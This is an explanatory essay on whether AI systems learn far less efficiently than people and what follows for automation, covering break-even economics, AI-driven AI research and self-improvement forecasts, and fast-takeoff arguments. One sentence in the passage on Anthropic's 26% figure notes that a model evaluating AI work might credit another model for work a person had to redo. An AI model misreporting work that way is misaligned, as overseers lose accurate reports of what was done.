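The writer Gwern suggests in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that such a method might come from training very large models differently. Developers usually make small adjustments to a model over an enormous amount of text. He proposes making relatively few, very large adjustments to a model with trillions of parameters, using a small but varied set of carefully chosen text. The training would also use strong regularization (measures such as weight decay that discourage memorising).

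His idea builds on two oddities of neural networks. In double descent, a network's mistakes on new examples increase as it nears the size needed to memorise its training data, then decrease as it grows larger. In grokking, a network suddenly starts getting new examples right long after it has memorised the ones it was trained on. Gwern thinks large adjustments could "catapult" a model from solutions that depend on memorised details to one that captures the general rule. The model would perform badly for most of its training and remember few of the details, which he thinks resembles how children develop.

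The weight decay results are consistent with part of this proposal, because a model far larger than usual for its text can still improve if something stops it from memorising. However, the largest model had only 7 parameters per token, compared with the brain's 750,000 connections per word, and the larger models learned best with smaller rather than bigger adjustments. Gwern himself rates the proposal "unlikely" and suggests testing it by briefly training multi-trillion-parameter models in this way, then checking whether they make fewer strange mistakes in arithmetic and in recognising small images.

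### Better learning or better data

Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers supplied more and better data, including data they made with reinforcement learning. His main evidence is how quickly open models catch up with closed ones by training on their answers. But those answers also reflect the closed model's training methods, so an open model can catch up quickly whether the closed one was better because of its data or because of how it learned.

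Measuring progress by computation can't show whether better methods are closing the gap, because a method can save computation by using more data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that developers following an earlier scaling law needed 1.75 to 4 times as much computation to reach the same loss as those following the Chinchilla law, which called for training smaller models on more text. With the corrected constants, a compute-optimal model could match Gopher's loss with about half the computation but would need nearly three times as many tokens. One of the best-known advances in efficient training therefore made models less sample-efficient, which supports Patel's argument.

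Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of better data by keeping the text fixed and changing only the method. In the ensemble experiments, which did this, models needed about two to five times less text, or ten times less if the *NanoGPT Slowrun* claim holds up. The BabyLM results are less useful because entrants can choose their own text. Sample efficiency can therefore improve without better data, though the improvement so far has been modest. The experiments used small models, so we can't infer from them how much leading developers have gained from better methods.

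Developers now have more reason to look for methods that learn more from the same amount of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Methods that seemed to waste computation when new text was plentiful become worthwhile once a developer has spare computation and no new text to train on.

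Data and learning are also harder to separate than Patel's argument implies, because the right data can make a model learn better. Small models don't reliably pick up tasks from a prompt until they have trained on billions of tokens, and by late 2026 leading models could work out unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most players who succeeded. Even if all of that improvement came from data, the newer models would still learn new games more efficiently than their predecessors. Premise 3 could therefore be false for what a model learns after pretraining, even if Patel is right that pretraining itself is nearly as wasteful as it was in 2022.

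## Whether inefficient learning prevents general capability

Even if premise 3 is true and AI systems continue to need thousands of times as many examples as people do, they might still learn to do most human work, because a developer has to teach each skill only once. A trained model is a file, so once it has learned to prepare a tax return, the developer can run copies of it on as many computers as it can afford. By contrast, a country that needs 100,000 accountants has to train 100,000 people.

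This is why Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, thinks a company can afford to have a model read every public project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, before it becomes a competent programmer. He takes AI companies' growing revenue as evidence that training for common tasks is already very valuable.

### When training pays for itself

If training a model for a task costs $F$, a person charges $h$ to do the task once, and the model costs $r$ to run, the developer recovers the training cost after

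$$N=\frac{F}{h-r}$$

tasks. In an invented case, training costs $20 million, a person charges $40 and the model costs $2 to run. Each task then saves $38, so automation pays above about 526,000 tasks. A thousand offices that each did the task ten times a week would almost reach that number in a year.

The same saving sets a limit on what the developer can spend on training for a rarer task.

| Times anyone will ever do the task | Most that training can cost |
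|---|---|
| 100 | $3,800 |
| 1,000 | $38,000 |
| 526,000 | $20 million |
| 100 million | $3.8 billion |

If a better method needed a tenth of the examples and the cost fell in proportion, training would cost $2 million and pay for itself after about 53,000 tasks. A method that needed a thousandth of the examples would pay for itself after 526. In this calculation, learning efficiency determines how rare a task can be before automating it loses money, but it doesn't limit how well the model can do common tasks.

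Checking for mistakes also reduces the saving. If checking takes $10 worth of someone's time per answer, the saving falls to $28 and the break-even point rises to about 714,000 answers. If checking costs $38 or more per answer, automation never recovers the cost of training, however low that cost was.

### Work that is hard to train for

Inefficient learning is most obviously a problem for rare tasks, but it can also be a problem for common tasks that keep changing. Suppose people do the task in the example 400,000 times a year, and new rules make the old training useless every six months. Each round of training then covers only 200,000 tasks, so it saves $7.6 million but costs $20 million.

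Some knowledge is useful in only one workplace. An office with its own unwritten way of settling expense claims might handle 2,000 of them a year, so a year's savings would justify at most $76,000 of training. A new employee might learn it in two weeks by asking colleagues. Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant. He expects that today's developers would collect emails and files from many successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. No restaurant owner learns the business that way, and he points out that such projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the records don't exist.

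Slow feedback is harder to overcome with money. A shop manager who changes suppliers may wait a year to learn whether the decision was good. If each round of trial and correction takes a year, a training method that needs 1,000 rounds in sequence would take 1,000 years. Copying also helps here, since 1,000 copies of an AI system running 1,000 shops would produce more results in their first year than a manager sees in a career. But the shops have to be similar, and their owners have to share the results. Pooling results helps much less with decisions that hardly anyone faces twice, such as whether a country should adopt a new currency.

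Physical practice also takes time. At 30 seconds each, a million attempts at picking up a glass would take one robot 347 days. A thousand robots could finish in a little over eight hours, but the developer would have to buy them and replace the glasses they break. Simulated practice is much cheaper, and it can replace physical practice if simulated glasses slip and break as real ones do.

The LessWrong essay that disputes premise 2 argues that even a permanent hundredfold gap in data efficiency wouldn't prevent rapid automation. In its account, people keep an economic advantage only where automating the work costs more than the wages it saves, and where the work requires adapting faster than a developer can train a model or a model can learn from its prompt. The expense claims meet both conditions, at least for now, while preparing an ordinary tax return probably meets neither.

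Most jobs mix the two kinds of work, and how they are mixed matters. For example, an accountant might have 100 clients, with 5% of the work unfamiliar to a model. If all of that 5% comes from five unusual clients, the model can handle the other 95 without her. If every client has one odd item, she still has to look at all 100 files. In the second case, cheaper routine work might increase demand for accountants, because more people could afford one. Patel reasons similarly when he bets that demand for human software engineers will rise, since he expects AI to make their work more valuable.

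### Whether unfamiliar work stays unfamiliar

The break-even calculation assumes that a developer pays separately for each task. Amodei hopes to avoid this by training models so broadly that they can handle new tasks without further training. A model trained on contracts, refunds and complaint letters might settle a dispute over a cancelled boat hire without having been trained on one. If it needs only a page of instructions that costs $200 to write, automation pays for itself from the sixth dispute onwards.

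The cost of automating a rare task depends mainly on how well a trained model learns from its prompt, so pretraining could remain extremely inefficient without affecting that cost. The evidence on how well models learn from prompts is mixed. The leading models of late 2025 failed most tasks in CL-bench, but GPT-6 Astra later did well at unfamiliar games.

Research gives a better indication of how systems handle new work, because the answers don't exist yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI research. Developers report that their models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, where the aim is to improve a measured result, but fail at complex debugging most of the time. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Its Claude models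 from 2025 did better than the person half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

That is a real improvement at something that seems to require judgement, although Anthropic was testing its own product. Cunningham and colleagues cite a less favourable independent study from 2026, in which Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI systems attempt four research projects autonomously and found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

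Other results provide little evidence about whether AI systems can do new work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must use the code and data behind a published paper to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is useful preparation for research, but someone else has already found the answer and written the program.

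Several prominent researchers have observed that AI agents now make real contributions to advanced research but find only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it may pick many apples on the first day and hardly any on the third, so the early total would be a poor guide to how many it could eventually pick.

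### Can an inefficient learner discover an efficient one?

AI research is the most important case because automating it could make premise 3 irrelevant. According to Patel, AI companies plan to handle jobs full of unfamiliar problems by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers find a way for AI systems to learn from less data.

An inefficient process can produce an efficient learner. Evolution produced the human brain even though it gets very little information from each lifetime, mainly how many offspring survived. But it needed hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. An AI system would have to find a better learning method in far fewer attempts, though it could start from everything people have written about learning.

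The number of attempts a company can afford depends on the cost of each test. Researchers can test some methods by training a small model on a fixed amount of text and measuring how well it predicts new text. If each test costs $1,000, a system that needs 10,000 attempts spends $10 million. If the idea works only in very large models and each test costs $10 million, the same search costs $100 billion. Inefficient learners could therefore be good at finding methods that work in small models but bad at finding those that work only in very large ones. Nobody knows whether a human-like learning method would work in small models.

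Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research Claude already does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company rates each kind of work from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, but no area had reached level 5.

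About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time that month. That many agents could partly make up for inefficient learning, because they can try a lot of ideas that don't work.

The 26% figure has serious limitations. Anthropic produced it from internal records such as Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, and outsiders can't check those records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges that AI developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. For example, a model might give another model credit for work that a person had to redo.

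The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people have to supervise it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, are concerned that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much research AI automates. They want companies to report more kinds of measures, including how much of their research spending goes to capital instead of labour.

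### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which can speed up research into better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask whether this feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate without additional researchers or computers, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The feedback does not guarantee acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

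They define algorithmic efficiency by the computation needed to train a model to a given ability, so an algorithm that needs half as much is twice as efficient. Research effort combines the work of people and AI systems with the computing power used for experiments. From past growth, they estimate that effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year. In their model, this means that research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same rate.

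The next step is to work out how much extra effort the better algorithms would provide. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For those points to double research effort, each one has to increase it by about 15%. As a condition, this is

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}}\times\ \varepsilon_{R,C}\ \times\underbrace{6.5}_{\text{capability from efficiency}}>1$$

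where $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional increase in research effort per index point, so it has to be more than $1/6.5$, or about 0.15.

Nobody has measured that increase directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from an Anthropic survey in which staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Since $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by about 48%, less than half the increase needed.

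They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be a gain of 2% to 4% per point over the same range. But the 9% figure is an average over a period when the benefit was probably rising, so the gain per point may be larger for the latest models than for earlier ones.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the other numbers. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that pretraining algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a tenfold estimate for training as a whole. If efficiency grows tenfold and research effort still triples, effort has to rise by only about 39% each time efficiency doubles, and their estimate of a 48% rise is enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had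 grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the model assumes, each unit of effort produces less progress than it seems to, and the required rise is larger.

In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call these calculations "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% estimate is therefore weak evidence that progress wasn't sustaining itself, and it isn't a reliable forecast.

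Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce a system that learns from few examples. Efficiency in this model means using less computation, and the Chinchilla law showed that developers can use less by training on more text. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They think AI systems could become very good at improving benchmark results while remaining less able to find a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments. They also think a narrow system might discover such a method while trying to raise a benchmark score, and it would then quickly become useful elsewhere.

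Progress can also stall when AI speeds up only part of the process. If training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computation, an AI system that makes one step ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it 100 times as efficient reduces the total only to 50.5, and getting below 50 requires improving the other step. If AI systems are good at making programs run faster but poor at inventing learning methods, progress could therefore speed up for a while and then slow down.

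Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In an August 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Both events could happen without any system learning a new job as quickly as a person does.

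### What people conclude from the gap

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) describes a scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. He considers this much more likely than most AI safety researchers do, and argues for it mainly from the human brain. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs roughly the same learning algorithm throughout, and that the algorithm must be fairly simple because the genome has little room to describe it. People invented farming, science and computers with essentially the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. If evolution produced such an algorithm, researchers could find it too.

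He admits that profitable technologies rarely make sudden advances that someone could have made many years earlier, though he mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. But a wheeled suitcase is much easier to invent than a general learning algorithm, so that example shows only that people can overlook something valuable for a long time.

According to the LessWrong essay, Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks AGI isn't near because nobody knows how to close the gap in learning efficiency. Byrnes agrees that nobody has published a solution but thinks one could arrive suddenly. They disagree about whether the current lack of a solution is evidence that AGI is far off, and the size of the gap can't settle that.

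Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its learning algorithm, which gives some support to Bouchard. Byrnes's view is somewhat supported by the falling price of computation. One commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, perhaps as much as a brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 in five years. If so, many small groups will be able to run experiments on a scale that only a few could afford before.

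The LessWrong essay rejects both conclusions, arguing that developers already roughly understand how to close most of any real gap, usually by using more computation on each example. They would still have to make methods such as world models and continual learning work together outside games. Progress would therefore be uneven, perhaps producing superhuman AI programmers well before systems with a lasting memory of their experiences. The essay argues that there is no durable barrier to automation or to dangerous abilities.

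This disagreement affects policy. If efficient learning requires more computation, governments can still influence who trains the most capable systems by controlling large data centres, but this won't work if Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card is enough.

One commenter on the essay takes a position between these, in which language models could become AGI just by growing from about ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion, without any breakthrough in sample efficiency. They would learn difficult new skills slowly, so they wouldn't quickly improve themselves into superintelligence. This view directly denies that general intelligence requires efficient learning, but it relies on a large extrapolation from today's models.

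LeCun also thinks that current language models lack something essential, but unlike Bouchard, he proposes a replacement, built around a world model.

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, not how profitable it is, so under his definition the economic argument doesn't affect whether a system is intelligent.

| Person or work | 1. General intelligence is, or requires, efficient learning | 2. AI learns much less efficiently than people | 3. Scale and known methods won't close the gap | What follows |
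|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Calls it one definition of intelligence | Accepts | Accepts for scale | AI automates common work first; even odds by 2032 of learning a job as well as a person |
| Byrnes | Judges AGI by what it can do, such as founding and running a company | Accepts | Accepts | A much better algorithm could arrive suddenly |
| Bouchard | Assumes that AGI requires it | Accepts | Accepts | AGI isn't near |
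| The LessWrong essay | Rejects it as a condition for disruptive AI | Rejects most of the claimed gap | Rejects, but expects to need more computation | No durable barrier |
| LeCun | Values fast learning but rejects the term "general" | Accepts | Accepts for language models | At best, researchers will be convinced within five years that they are on a good path |
| Chollet | Accepts as a definition | Accepted in 2019; Astra's results count against it in simple games | His definition leaves this open | Success on one kind of test doesn't prove AGI |
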